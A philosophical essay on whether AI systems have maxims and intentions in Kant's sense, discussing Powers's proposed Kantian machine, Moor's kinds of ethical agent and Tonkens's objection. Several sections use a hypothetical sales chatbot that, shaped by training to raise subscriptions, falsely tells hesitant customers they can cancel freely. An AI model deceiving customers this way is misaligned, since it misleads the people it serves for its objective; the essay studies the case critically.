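# Whether AI systems act on maxims and intentions as Kantian ethics requires

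## What Kant's tests ask about an action

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), a German philosopher, held that the moral quality of an action depends on the principle the agent acts on, which he called a maxim, and not on the action's results. Two of his rules are well known outside philosophy: act only on a maxim you could will to be a law for everyone, and never use a person merely as a means. People now apply the second rule to machines when they complain that a chatbot or a video feed is using them. In Kant's sense, the complaint assumes that something in the machine or behind it has a maxim, or at least an intention. An agent intends the outcome it acts to bring about and the steps it takes as means, but not the side effects it merely foresees. Philosophers disagree about whether any AI system meets that condition, and much of the disagreement concerns details of tests that Kant wrote for human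 beings.

### Maxims

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant defines a maxim as the "subjective principle of the volition", meaning the principle an agent in fact acts on, which may differ from the law on which every rational being ought to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the general form as "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E", where A is a type of action, C a type of circumstance and E an end. Kant's best-known example is a man who borrows on a lying promise. The circumstance is that he believes himself short of money, the action is to borrow on a promise to repay that he knows he will not keep, and the end is to get out of his difficulty.

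A maxim includes the purpose of an action as well as the behaviour. Two borrowers may sign the same form, take the same sum and both default, one because he lost his job and the other because he never meant to repay. The bank's records of the two loans match, but Kant's tests apply to the borrowers' maxims, which differ.

All human willing, including selfish willing, rests on a maxim, so having one is not a moral achievement. But it does require a will, which Kant attributes only to rational beings. He describes the will as a capacity to determine oneself to action in accord with the representation of laws. Kant's agent represents a rule and acts on it, whereas a thermostat's behaviour only fits one. It is hard to say how much this requires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means* calls specifying precisely what Kant means by a maxim "notoriously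 difficult".

### The universal law test

Kant's first formula permits an agent to act only on a maxim that he could at the same time will to be a law for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, lays this out as a procedure:

1. State the maxim, with its action, circumstance and purpose.
2. Recast it as a law of nature, so that everyone in those circumstances acts that way by natural necessity.
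3. Check whether one can even conceive of acting on the maxim in a world with that law.
4. If so, check whether one could rationally will to do so.

Acting on a maxim that fails at step 3 violates a perfect duty, which allows no exceptions to suit the agent's inclinations. Acting on one that fails only at step 4 violates an imperfect duty, which requires the agent to adopt a policy, such as helping others, but leaves some choice about when and how far to act on it.

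The lying promise fails at step 3. Suppose that everyone who is short of money makes promises they do not intend to keep, and that everyone knows it. Nobody would then lend on such a promise; Kant expects people to laugh at it as vain pretence. But the borrower's plan works only if a lender believes him. He therefore has to imagine a world in which people trust such promises, because his maxim depends on that trust, and also do not trust them, because everyone acts on his maxim.

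The maxim of making a false promise is coherent by itself, and people often act on it successfully. The contradiction also doesn't depend on whether a world without promises would be unpleasant, or on the risk that the liar might lose other people's trust. Kant sets aside the worry about trust as a matter of prudence, because someone who is merely prudent has no reason to keep a promise when breaking it would benefit him.

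Kant's example of a maxim that passes step 3 but fails step 4 is never helping anyone. A world of people who never help each other could exist, but Kant objects that whoever willed it would deprive himself of help he will at some time want. This objection depends on the agent having needs he cannot always meet alone. A being without needs would not face the conflict, at least not in this way. The argument against the lying promise requires only that the agent be trying to get something by making a promise.

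### Why the lender cannot share the borrower's end

Kant's second formula concerns humanity, by which he means the capacity to set ends and to act on rational principles. One must use humanity, in oneself and in others, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". The worth of a thing depends on what somebody wants it for. Persons are ends in the further sense that their worth limits what anyone may do to them in pursuit of other purposes. The formula still allows people to use one another. A passenger who uses a taxi driver to cross town does the driver no wrong, since the passenger pays a price the driver can agree to.

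Kant writes that the lender cannot possibly agree to the borrower's way of behaving towards him, and so cannot "contain in himself the end of this action". That end is the borrower's immediate one, to have the money without ever paying it back. The lender could not share it even if he would gladly support the borrower's further purpose, such as curing cancer. He has agreed to a loan, but no loan is taking place. If he knew the promise was false, he could only pretend to accept it as a promise.

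### Modern accounts of using someone merely as a means

Kant said little more than this about the phrase, and his readers have developed several incompatible accounts of it, all of which need some notion of "using". On one definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, an agent uses another person if she intentionally does something to or with that person to realize her end, and intends the person's presence or participation to contribute to it. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a falling child does not use the spectator, because he does not intend the spectator's presence to help him. A pilot who foresees that his bombs will harm bystanders, but does not intend their presence to contribute to his end, does not use them either, though his act may still be wrong. If this definition is right, using a person already involves intention, however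 "merely" is interpreted.

One of Kant's tests asks whether the person affected by an action could share the agent's end. On Christine Korsgaard's reading, someone who lends money on a false promise of repayment cannot share the borrower's end, because the deception prevents him from choosing whether to contribute to it. This reading seems to condemn too much, since lost hikers who secretly follow a stranger down a mountain also prevent him from choosing, and few people would think they wrong him. On another reading, a person cannot share an end if pursuing it would be irrational given ends of his own that he will not give up. This explains why the lender, who needs his money for rent, cannot share the borrower's end. But it also condemns a tennis player who wants to be sole champion, because her opponent cannot rationally adopt that end. Both readings refer to the agent's intention, because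 we have to know her end before we can ask whether anyone could share it.

**Possible consent.** O'Neill holds that using someone merely as a means is acting on a maxim to which that person could not consent. Deceit and coercion are the central cases. The victim cannot stop the act by refusing, either because he does not know what he would be refusing or because his refusal would be ignored, as when a mugger takes his wallet anyway. Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, objects that this account includes people whom nobody is using. If I let a man drown on a maxim of never helping, he cannot consent to my maxim, but I am not using him for anything. The encyclopedia also discusses a version that leaves out maxims and considers only whether the other person could avert the use by dissenting. In this version, the agent's intention matters only for determining whether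 she is using him. It has trouble with the case of an unconscious jogger, who cannot dissent from resuscitation.

Derek Parfit's variant, possible *rational* consent, depends on what the other person would have sufficient reason to accept. It appears to allow killing one man to stop a train that would kill five, since he might have sufficient reason to agree. Most Kantians reject it.

On a simple **actual consent** account, I use you merely as a means if I use you and you have not in fact agreed. Kleingeld adds that the agent must, as a matter of moral principle, make the use conditional on the other person's genuine consent. She supports this with the case of a dictator who forces prisoners into lethal experiments and laughs when one of them turns out to be willing. His willingness does not change how the dictator acts towards him. Kleingeld's account depends more than any of the others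 on what goes on in the agent. Even whether the agent "uses" someone depends on the agent's own reasoning. For example, a woman at a dark festival who sits on a comatose man, thinking he is a large bag, does not use him in Kant's sense.

Some proposals rely less on consent. Parfit also offers a rough definition on which we use someone merely as a means if we use him and regard him as a mere tool. On this definition, a gangster who would do anything to a barista, but simply pays for his coffee, treats her merely as a means even though he does nothing wrong. Fahmy (2023), in *Never Merely as a Means*, argues that consent cannot decide every case and that the verdict depends on whether the use violates a duty owed to the person. On Fahmy's account, a machine that owes no duties could not use anyone merely as a means, because it would have no duty to violate.

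### Permissibility and moral worth

Kant distinguishes whether an act is permissible from whether it has moral worth. He gives moral worth only to acts done from duty, that is, because the moral law requires them. His shopkeeper who charges everyone fairly because it is good for business acts in conformity with duty but earns no esteem for it. More surprisingly, the same is true of the person who helps others because he enjoys their happiness. Kant then imagines that grief has left this man without sympathy, but he still helps because he ought to. Kant says that only now does the action have its authentic moral worth.

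Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, distinguishes the outward action from the maxim behind it. A man who resuscitates joggers only for his own glory acts outwardly in accord with duty, but on an impermissible maxim. Some actions, such as taking organs from an unsuspecting healthy person, cannot be performed without using someone merely as a means, and these are wrong whatever the surgeon's further purposes. For Kleingeld, whether you use someone merely as a means depends on more than the harm you cause. If chemicals from your mine poison a neighbour's well, you violate Kant's formula whether you deliberately used her land as a dump or were negligent, but you used her merely as a means only in the first case.

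When the agent is a machine, people often confuse whether an act has moral worth with whether it is permissible. A program's lack of respect for the moral law is a reason to deny its acts moral worth, but it does not by itself rule out asking whether those acts are permissible. Some philosophers hold that intentions never affect permissibility, and Kant recognized duties of right, which concern outward conduct and which others may enforce. Still, Kleingeld's move from judging maxims to judging outward actions assumes that agents have maxims of some kind. She allows only that one can sometimes judge an action without knowing the details of its maxim, and she does not say how to judge an action that has no maxim.

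### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The American philosopher James Moor offered a vocabulary for saying how much of this a machine might have. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), distinguishes:

- *Ethical impact agents*, whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- *Implicit ethical agents*, whose designers have built ethical considerations into them, usually for safety or security. A cash machine that checks the balance and hands out the right amount is one.
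- *Explicit ethical agents*, which process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out what to do, even where principles conflict.
- *Full ethical agents*, which do all this and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

Moor thought research should focus on explicit agents, though he regarded sophisticated ones as still science fiction. He proposed to judge their competence by asking them to justify their decisions. Language models now write such justifications on request, so this evidence is much easier to get than it was in 2009, but it is harder to establish whether a justification has anything to do with the decision.

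Moor also describes explicit agents as acting *from* ethics and not merely according to it. This sounds like Kant's distinction but is weaker, because Moor's argument is about competence. He argues that a chess program plays well without consciousness or free will, and that an ethical program might likewise decide well if it has the right information and processes it properly. For Kant, getting the answer right would leave open whether the agent had a will at all. Moor adds that we may find it useful to describe a complex program *as if* it had beliefs and goals, a practice the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance. But Moor applies it even to a spelling checker, and he notes that one can adopt it without believing that the computer believes anything. Describing a machine this way therefore doesn't show that it has maxims.

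### The sceptical argument

Put together, these materials yield a short argument that Kant's prohibition has no application to AI systems:

1. To use someone merely as a means, one must act on a maxim.
2. AI systems have no maxims.
3. So no AI system uses anyone merely as a means.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Kleingeld and O'Neill both support step 1, since each defines the wrong by reference to the agent's maxim or practical reasoning. Accounts based on the other person's ability to refuse give it weaker support, because they require the agent to intend something, but perhaps an intention could exist without a full maxim behind it. For step 2, the sceptic can cite Kant's restriction of wills to rational beings and Moor's judgement that full ethical agents are unlikely in the foreseeable future. Neither quite proves step 2, because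 Kant's restriction leaves open which beings are rational, and Moor's full ethical agents have consciousness and free will, which may be more than having a maxim requires.

The conclusion is also narrower than it looks. Suppose a company trains a sales chatbot to increase subscriptions, and the chatbot starts falsely telling hesitant customers that they can cancel whenever they like. These customers are in much the same position as Kant's lender. We could look in three places for something the test could judge.

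One candidate for an AI system's maxim is its *policy*, the written or learned rule that determines what it does in each situation it observes. The rule "When a customer hesitates, promise free cancellation" states a circumstance and an action, as a maxim does, but no purpose. Whether such a rule can count as a maxim directly affects step 2.

The *objective* is what the system is built or trained to achieve, here more subscriptions, and it might supply the missing purpose. This would require evidence that the chatbot promises cancellation in order to increase subscriptions, not just that training rewarded it for doing so. Such evidence would cast doubt on step 2, and also on step 1 for anyone who thinks an intention is enough.

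Another candidate is the system's *designers*, the people and companies that specify, train and release it. They have maxims if anyone does. Even if the sceptic's two premises and conclusion are all true, the company may have used its customers merely as means, with the chatbot as its instrument. Kleingeld's question about the mine then becomes whether the company meant the chatbot to deceive people or was careless about what training would produce. Each of the eight cases below, beginning with Thomas Powers's 2006 proposal for a Kantian machine, bears on a step of the argument through one or more of these candidates.

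## Powers's machine that checks maxims for consistency

Thomas Powers, a philosopher at the University of Delaware, wrote his 1995 dissertation, "Formalism in Kant's Ethics", according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. A formalist holds that the categorical imperative, Kant's name for the supreme principle of morality, tests a maxim by its logical form. If formalists are right, a computer might be able to run the test. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) describes three accounts of how the test works, each of which gives the computer a different job. The article discusses possible designs and does not report a working program.

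### Why the universal law test

The 2011 reprint of Powers's *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* begins with people who do good or harm through their tools, for example by calming a riot with a televised speech or killing someone with a hammer. A computer comes closer to machine ethics when it does good because its programmer intended it to. Powers thinks that machines need something like practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do, to be "ethical in themselves", and that this reasoning must result in action that causes or avoids morally relevant harm or benefit. In Moor's vocabulary, such a machine is roughly an explicit ethical agent.

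Utilitarians treat moral deliberation as essentially arithmetic. An agent estimates how each available action would affect everyone concerned and picks the one with the greatest total utility. Powers doesn't claim that this arithmetic is impossible to program, but he finds rule-based theories such as Kant's promising because they offer "a computational structure for judgment". A utilitarian machine needs forecasts and a common scale for everyone's gains and losses, whereas a consistency test seems to need only a maxim and some logic. Kant's mere-means test would be harder to program than the consistency test, since the machine would have to recognise persons, distinguish using them from merely affecting them, and work out what they could agree to.

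### From a maxim to a verdict

Powers set out the basic idea a year earlier in *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005). On one formalist interpretation of Kant, a machine could classify prospective actions as forbidden, permissible or obligatory by applying a simple consistency test to their maxims.

The machine first needs the maxim in a form it can process. As the philosopher Elijah Millgram describes it, a maxim captures why the agent proposes to act, so a program needs a place for the purpose as well as for the behaviour. With C for the circumstances, P for the purpose and A for the action, a simple notation is:

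(C and P) → A

To universalize the maxim, the machine applies it to every agent x:

for every x: (C(x) and P(x)) → A(x)

For Kant's borrower, C(x) means that x is short of money, P(x) means that x wants to get out of the difficulty, and A(x) means that x borrows on a promise x will not keep.

This formula resembles a policy more than a maxim, because it treats the purpose as one more condition and doesn't express that the agent borrows *in order to* get out of difficulty. Someone who is short of money, wants relief and makes a false promise purely as a joke also satisfies the formula.

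Kantians usually get the three verdicts from two runs of the test:

- The action is forbidden if universalizing its maxim produces a contradiction.
- The action is obligatory if universalizing the maxim of omitting it produces a contradiction.
- The action is merely permissible if neither run produces one.

The programmer has to be careful about what counts as omitting an action. Suppose that the maxim of never repaying loans and the maxim of repaying them with stolen money both fail the test. The two are incompatible, so if the program counts every maxim incompatible with a failed one as obligatory, it will classify repayment with stolen money as obligatory, and also as forbidden because that maxim failed too. The failure of "never repay" should establish only that one must repay somehow.

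### Deducing actions from facts

On the view Powers calls mere consistency, the machine straightforwardly deduces actions from facts. It stores the facts as sentences, adds the universalized maxim, and checks whether it can derive both a sentence and its negation.

Suppose the machine stores only that a man named Otto is short of money and wants to get out of his difficulty. It derives from the universal law that Otto and everyone else in his position make false promises. No stored sentence connects false promises with disbelieving lenders, so the machine finds no contradiction and returns "permissible" for an act that Kant chose as a clear example of a forbidden one.

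Powers already had this worry in 2005. A consistency test can generate results, Powers wrote, but it may be vacuous, in the sense that it would only forbid obviously contradictory maxims. A plan to lend Otto the money while refusing to lend it to him would fail, but nobody needs a machine to rule that out. Powers considers adding a set of subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules. Three such rules would deal with Otto:

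1. If everyone who is short of money promises falsely, every lender knows it.
2. A lender who knows it believes no promise from anyone short of money.
3. Otto gets money by his promise only if a lender believes it.

The machine also needs a sentence saying that Otto's plan succeeds, meaning that he gets money by his promise. It derives from the universal law and rule 1 that lenders know what people like Otto do. It then derives from rule 2 that no lender believes him, and from rule 3 that he gets no money by his promise. This contradicts the sentence about his plan, so the machine returns "forbidden".

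Somebody has to give the machine the sentence about the plan, because it states what Otto is trying to do. Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, places the contradiction in what the borrower wills, which includes getting the money. Otto hasn't got the money yet, so a plain list of facts about him would not include his success.

Somebody also has to write the rules about lenders, and the verdict depends mostly on these rules. Rule 2 is a claim about human psychology, so the test again relies on forecasts, although they now concern an imagined world. A programmer who already believes that lying promises are wrong can easily choose rules that give that verdict. Where people disagree about an action, I expect them to disagree about the buttressing rules too, and the logic cannot settle that disagreement.

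A large stock of rules is also more likely to contain rules that conflict. If two of them conflict in Otto's case, the machine can derive a contradiction whatever maxim it tests, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. It will then forbid both repaying the loan and not repaying it.

### Rules with exceptions

Powers's second view of the categorical imperative treats it as commonsense practical reasoning and draws on nonmonotonic logic. Ordinary deductive logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A nonmonotonic logic lets the machine withdraw a conclusion in light of a new fact. This suits everyday rules, most of which have exceptions that nobody can list in advance.

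Suppose Ana has borrowed Ben's car and promised to return the keys tonight. The machine stores the rule that people who promise to return something ought to return it, unless there is information to the contrary. It derives that Ana ought to return the keys. When it later receives the information that Ben is drunk and plans to drive, it withdraws that conclusion. A purely deductive machine would have kept the conclusion and perhaps added its opposite.

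*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* cites the logician Raymond Reiter's 1980 paper on default reasoning, which gives this kind of inference an exact form. A default in Reiter's logic has a condition that the machine must have established, an assumption that must be consistent with everything else it accepts, and a conclusion. For Ana, the condition is that she promised, and the assumption and the conclusion are both that she ought to return the keys. The machine applies its defaults until no more apply. Logicians call the resulting set of sentences an extension.

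Defaults would suit many of the buttressing rules, since lenders usually, but not always, stop lending when they hear that borrowers lie. In 2005 Powers listed nonmonotonic inference among the challenges for a rule-based machine, and by 2006 he was using it as one of his ways of reading Kant.

Two defaults can still conflict. In a late essay, Kant discusses a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. A machine with a default for telling the truth and a default for protecting people may produce two extensions, one in which it must answer truthfully and one in which it must lie. The basic logic does not select between them. Wright criticises a 2007 attempt by the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia to model such a conflict because it does not sufficiently respect the priority of enforceable duties of right over duties of ethics. Wright thinks, with some reservations, that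 nonmonotonic programs can handle these conflicts. But the priority Wright wants to build in comes from Kant's theory of justice, so the programmer has to supply it.

The machine also has a computational limit. It must check that an assumption is consistent with everything else before it applies a default, and no program can do this in every case in full first-order logic. In practice, programmers can avoid the problem by restricting the machine to a finite number of people, objects and actions.

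A more Kantian difficulty is deciding what counts as an exception. Ben's drunkenness changes the circumstances, so Ana now has a different maxim to test. Ana's wish to have the car for the weekend is also a new fact, but Kant would not let it cancel her promise, because keeping it is a perfect duty. A programmer can enter either fact as an exception just as easily, and the logic only specifies what follows from the exceptions he enters.

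### Fitting a maxim into a set

On Powers's third view, coherency, ethical deliberation follows a logic similar to that of belief revision, the theory of how to change a set of beliefs when new information conflicts with it. His references include a standard work on the subject, *Knowledge in Flux* (1988) by the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors.

Let K be the set of maxims and beliefs that the machine currently holds, and m a new maxim. If m is consistent with K, the machine adds it. If not, the machine removes just enough from K to make room for m and then adds it. Logicians write this as:

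K * m = (K ÷ not-m) + m

Here K * m is the revised set, ÷ means removing a sentence together with whatever would bring it back, and + means adding one. Suppose the machine holds that one keeps agreements and that it has agreed to give a lesson every Sunday. A new maxim, to work elsewhere every Sunday for double pay, conflicts with these, so the machine has to remove something. A ranking of how firmly it holds each item determines what it removes.

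Unlike deduction, belief revision lets the machine recover from a contradiction instead of deriving every sentence from it. But the standard theory always accepts the new sentence and gives up something older. This makes sense when the new sentence is reliable evidence, such as a thermometer reading, and much less sense when it is a proposal to break an agreement. A Kantian machine must be able to reject the new sentence, so its designers would have to change the procedure and also supply the ranking that determines which sentences to give up.

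Powers's worry about vacuity returns if the machine starts with an empty set, because it would then accept any first maxim that does not contradict itself. Given "make false promises when short of money" and "keep every promise," the machine would add whichever came first, and the other would then conflict with it. A designer could avoid this by starting the machine with a good set of maxims, but then the test would no longer determine which maxims are good.

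This procedure is also doubtfully Kantian. Kant compares a maxim with its own universal version, not with the agent's other maxims, which may be perfectly coherent even if the agent is a practised swindler. Wright does find a place for revision in Kant's philosophy of law, where a conflict between strict legal obligations is a reason to revise them until the system is consistent. But on Wright's reading, Kant gives the authority to do this to public institutions, not to individuals acting alone, because people who each followed their own judgement about rights would wrong one another even if they were all perfectly ethical.

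### A maxim for one person on one day

None of these procedures deals easily with overly narrow maxims, a problem that Kant's readers have long discussed. Suppose Otto narrows his maxim to say that on 3 March, if he is Otto Brandt of 14 Mill Lane and is short of money, he will borrow 400 euros from his cousin on a promise he won't keep. Universalized, this becomes a law for everyone who is Otto Brandt of 14 Mill Lane on 3 March, and only one person meets that description. Rule 1 above applies only if everyone short of money promises falsely, so it doesn't apply here. Lenders go on trusting borrowers and Otto gets his money. The deductive machine therefore finds no contradiction, and Otto can submit another such maxim on 4 March by changing the date.

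Belief revision may not rule out Otto's maxim either. If the machine already has a rule that people should keep promises, it can accept the maxim with a very small change to that rule, an exception for one person on one day.

A programmer who banned names and dates could still get maxims that fit only one person, because an ordinary description, such as "a left-handed baker with two green scarves and a broken accordion", can pick out one person too. Banning all detail would be worse, because some details should change the verdict. For example, Otto may keep the money if his cousin has told him to treat it as a gift.

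A better reply is that if a maxim were a law of nature, everyone would know it. If it were a law that Otto Brandt lies on 3 March, his cousin would know this and refuse to lend. The contradiction then returns, provided the programmer rewrites rule 1 so that lenders know every such law, however narrow. This handles names and dates well, but it works less well if Otto chooses a circumstance that his cousin cannot observe. If the maxim applies only to people who dreamt about a particular seven-digit number the night before, the cousin may know the law and still lend, since as far as he can tell, Otto almost certainly had no such dream.

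Kantians have another reply, which I find more convincing. The test applies to the maxim the agent really acts on, and Otto's dream plays no part in why he borrows. He would have made the same false promise after a different dream. His real maxim is something like borrowing on a false promise whenever he needs money and can get away with it, and that maxim fails the test. This reply works only if there is a fact about which considerations move Otto, even if he is dishonest or confused about them. It is much less clear what the corresponding fact could be for the machine.

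### Whose maxims the machine checks

In Kant's procedure, the person who tests the maxim is also the person who is about to act on it. A machine that runs a consistency test computes a verdict on a maxim written down by a programmer, another program or Otto. If Otto writes down the version with the dream, the machine has no deeper maxim of its own that we could hold it to.

People often evaluate maxims that aren't their own. A judge can work out what a swindler's principle was and why it fails without being a swindler. Similarly, a program that correctly forbids the lying promise has evaluated Otto's maxim, but this doesn't show that the program acts on any maxim. So someone who doubts that machines act on maxims can accept everything in Powers's proposal, unless their doubt rests on the claim that no machine could represent a maxim.

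The test could be used to control what a system does. Suppose the company whose sales chatbot falsely promises free cancellation adds a component that blocks any message whose maxim fails the test. The chatbot's outward conduct might improve a great deal, but something has to supply a maxim for each message. If a separate program writes "reassure the customer about her options" next to a message that the chatbot selected because such messages raise subscriptions, the component checks a maxim that had no part in producing the message. To show that the system acts on the maxims it checks, we would need evidence that each maxim, including its purpose, helps determine what the system does, and a record of correct verdicts doesn't provide that evidence.

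Until someone has such evidence, the clearest maxims belong to the designers. They choose the notation, the buttressing rules, the exceptions and the ranking. If they write these so that a profitable deception passes the consistency check, we can ask what maxim they acted on.

Powers makes modest claims about agency. He takes the central question of machine ethics to be whether a machine could exhibit a "simulacrum of ethical deliberation", meaning an imitation of it. He adds that achieving only this would not count against the machine, because it could be that "a great many humans do no better". *Machines and Moral Reasoning*, his 2009 magazine article, starts from a similar thought about intelligence. He recalls the mathematician Alan Turing's view that successfully imitating a human conversation is enough for intelligence, and wonders whether playing good chess or sweeping a cluttered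 room might count as well.

The remark about humans is a fair answer to anyone who demands that machines deliberate better than people do, but it is a weaker reply to the sceptic. Someone who never thinks about his principles, or who copies his neighbours, still acts on a maxim in Kant's sense. He may therefore differ from the machine in having a maxim, even if he deliberates no better than it does.

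Wright also uses the word "simulacrum", but to state the objection that a machine that cannot act on an ethical principle it freely chooses can at best produce a simulacrum of ethical action. Wright avoids this objection by proposing machines that comply with duties of right, which can be specified completely without mentioning the agent's maxim. A debtor who pays on time meets his contractual obligation whether he does it to honour his promise or because he fears a lawsuit, and a payment program could meet it too. This gives engineers a definite target, but it abandons Powers's plan of having the machine test maxims.

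## Tonkens's objection that a programmed machine cannot act from its own principles

A program of the kind Powers described would apply Kant's test to a maxim. In *A Challenge for Machine Ethics* (2009), the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that a machine built to obey the moral law would still not be a moral agent in Kant's sense. He also argued that if engineers did manage to build such an agent, building it would itself violate Kant's ethics. His paper concerns artificial moral agents, which are machines that make and carry out moral decisions without step-by-step human direction. Jeffrey White quotes the argument at length in *Autonomous Reboot* and then tries to refute it.

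### The argument in six steps

White quotes Tonkens as saying that moral actions conform to the categorical imperative, "are done out of duty", and come from rational and free beings. In a passage of his article reproduced by VroniPlag Wiki, a site that documents plagiarism, Tonkens adds that rational beings determine their own duties. For him, freedom includes the ability to do wrong. Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, quote him as holding that humans are moral agents only because they can violate the moral law, and that acting dutifully is an achievement partly because one could have acted otherwise.

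The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent in Kant's sense is rational and free, and so able to act against the moral law.
2. People who build ethical machines want machines that never act wrongly.
3. The rules in such a machine would fix everything it does, so it could not act against the moral law.
4. So it would not be free, and would not be a moral agent in Kant's sense.
5. If engineers built a free machine instead, it would be an end in itself, and they would have made it merely as a means to human ends.
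6. So building it would violate the categorical imperative.

Step 1 is plausible if a "moral agent" is a being with duties, because duties are commands, and a command makes sense only for someone who might disobey it. But Step 1 does not hold for every being with a will. Kant describes a holy will, such as God's, which is rational but cannot do wrong because it necessarily agrees with the moral law.

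Step 3 rests on Tonkens's claim that the programmed rules would predetermine all the machine's actions. His example is a military robot that could not withhold fire when it received a sound order. The claim fits a machine with hand-written rules better than one that learns. A machine with a learned policy can break the rule its designers most wanted it to keep, so it can act against the moral law in an everyday sense.

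Tonkens could defend the step by arguing that a learned policy still fixes what the machine does, and that nothing is free if earlier causes fix its behaviour. Philosophers call the second claim incompatibilism, and most of the first half of the argument depends on it. But Kant also believed that earlier causes determine human actions, considered as events in time. He wrote in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that if we knew enough about a man's mind and circumstances, we could calculate his conduct as certainly as an eclipse and still maintain that he is free. So for Kant, a machine cannot differ from us simply because its behaviour has causes.

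### Whether the engineer does wrong

Steps 5 and 6 concern a different machine, one that really is free. Tonkens uses both of Kant's formulas to argue against building it. Under the mere-means test, he objects that the reasons people give for developing such machines "are all oriented towards the satisfaction of human ends". Under the universal law test, he thinks it hypocritical to ask machines to follow rules that do not permit their creation. He adds that a machine that reasoned well would discover this and find its own existence morally abhorrent.

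The charge of hypocrisy depends on the charge of using the machine merely as a means. Kant's rules forbid creating the machine only if some argument shows that creating it is wrong, and Tonkens supplies the mere-means argument. Even if creating the machine were wrong, the machine wouldn't have to condemn its own existence. Someone whose father won his mother over with a false promise of marriage can condemn the promise without thinking that he himself ought not to exist.

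White has two replies. The first appeals to conscience, which he thinks Tonkens neglects. Kant writes that a person who knows he has acted in agreement with his conscience has done all that anyone can demand of him. White infers that an engineer who creates a Kantian agent in good conscience, and then lets it live autonomously as an end in itself, violates no duty. The machine would have no reason for self-disgust either.

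White takes his other reply from Laszlo Versenyi, who argued in 1974 that a moral agent is an end in itself whatever its body is made of. On Versenyi's account, the moral law requires us to promote moral ends, which need not be distinctively human. If we can make beings who will promote them too, he argues, declining to make them would neglect one of our natural gifts, and we could not will such neglect as a universal law. On this view, building Kantian machines can be a duty, and White also defends that stronger conclusion.

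The appeal to good conscience is not enough to answer Tonkens. In a chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (edited by Kim and Schönecker, 2022), Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker explain that for Kant, conscience judges whether someone has submitted their maxim to practical reason, not what their duty objectively is. An engineer may examine his maxim carefully and still be mistaken. His good conscience would then be a reason not to blame him, but it wouldn't make the act permissible.

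White gives a better answer by requiring the engineer to let the machine live as an end in itself. Kant forbids using someone *merely* as a means, and Tonkens's evidence shows only that people want these machines for human purposes. Parents who have a child partly because they need help on the farm wrong the child only if they treat it as nothing more than a farmhand. An engineer who builds a free machine to nurse patients could likewise respect its refusal to nurse them.

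Tonkens would say that nobody in machine ethics wants this. To treat the machine as an end, people would have to recognise its dignity and give it rights like their own, and he thinks they should refuse by default. He may well be right about what engineers want, since few companies would invest in a robot nurse that could resign. That is a reason to expect that nobody will build a free machine under White's condition, but it doesn't show that building one would be wrong.

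Versenyi's argument is weaker. Kant recognises a duty to develop our talents, but it is imperfect, so people may choose which talents to develop. Benossi and Bernecker hold that people may even prevent robots from becoming moral agents, because we can conceive and will a world in which everyone does so. They think it would be wrong to do the same to a child, who already has practical reason at least potentially, whereas robots lack even its preconditions.

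### Inclination, freedom and moral feeling

Chakraborty and Bhuyan name two things a machine would lack. A Kantian agent feels a tension between her inclinations and the moral law and sides with the law, and she can turn the maxim of her own action into a law for everyone.

Powers considered a machine's lack of inclinations an advantage. Chakraborty and Bhuyan quote him as saying that his machine would not suffer from weakness of will and would have no need for regret or acts of conscience. They reply that a being with no inclinations to overcome does not choose the law over anything. They allow that a machine might acquire practical reason by learning from experience, but deny that it would have a will, because it would never have gone through the conflict between inclination and the law.

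This fits Kant's example of the grieving man, whose help has moral worth, better than it fits Kant's account of the will, because a holy will is still a will even though it has no contrary inclinations to overcome.

Powers's machine may test other people's maxims, so it need not meet the other requirement, that an agent universalise her own. But a machine can universalise its own maxim only if it has one, which the sceptic denies. The requirement therefore can't be used to prove that machines have no maxims.

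Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, emphasise freedom of the will. Kant thought that impulses determine what an animal chooses but only influence what a human chooses, because humans can determine their own choices independently of impulse. Manna and Nath argue that AI systems lack this power because they cannot go beyond their programming. They also argue that these systems follow only hypothetical imperatives, commands of the form "if you want this, do that", with the user's happiness as the goal. In their view, encoding the categorical imperative would not change this, because the system would still be carrying out a command to achieve some set of goals.

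This last point seems mistaken. A rule can be unconditional within a system even if the person who put it there had a further purpose. Parents may teach a child to tell the truth because honest people do better in life, and the child may still come to treat honesty as binding whether or not it brings any advantage.

Benossi and Bernecker add that an agent must act on her *representation* of a law, and they find it implausible that robots do more than follow rules blindly. The agent must also be free and autonomous. They adopt Kleingeld and Marcus Willaschek's reading of autonomy, on which the agent need not be the author of the moral law but must be the source of its binding force on her. Benossi and Bernecker object that a robot's law would ultimately come from what Kant calls an "alien hand", whether a programmer wrote it or the robot learned it, and that robots also seem unable to make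 the law binding on themselves.

If agents don't have to create the moral law themselves, however, it shouldn't matter much where a robot got that law. Most people get their moral principles from parents and teachers. The objection then rests on the claim that a robot cannot make a law binding on itself, which Benossi and Bernecker do little to support beyond saying that it seems so.

They also consider whether a robot could have a holy will, with volitions that automatically agree with practical reason. They doubt it, because a self-driving car may have one rule for protecting life and another for maximising comfort, and these can conflict. This makes robots more like human beings, who can also go against practical reason. But then, they argue, robots would need something like the feelings through which the moral law affects humans. Kant lists four:

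- moral feeling, which is pleasure or displeasure at noticing that one's action agrees or disagrees with the law;
- conscience;
- love of one's neighbour;
- respect for oneself.

Kant thinks nobody can have a duty to acquire these feelings, because a person must already have them to be receptive to duty. Benossi and Bernecker conclude that we have no idea what it would take to build a robot that met Kant's conditions.

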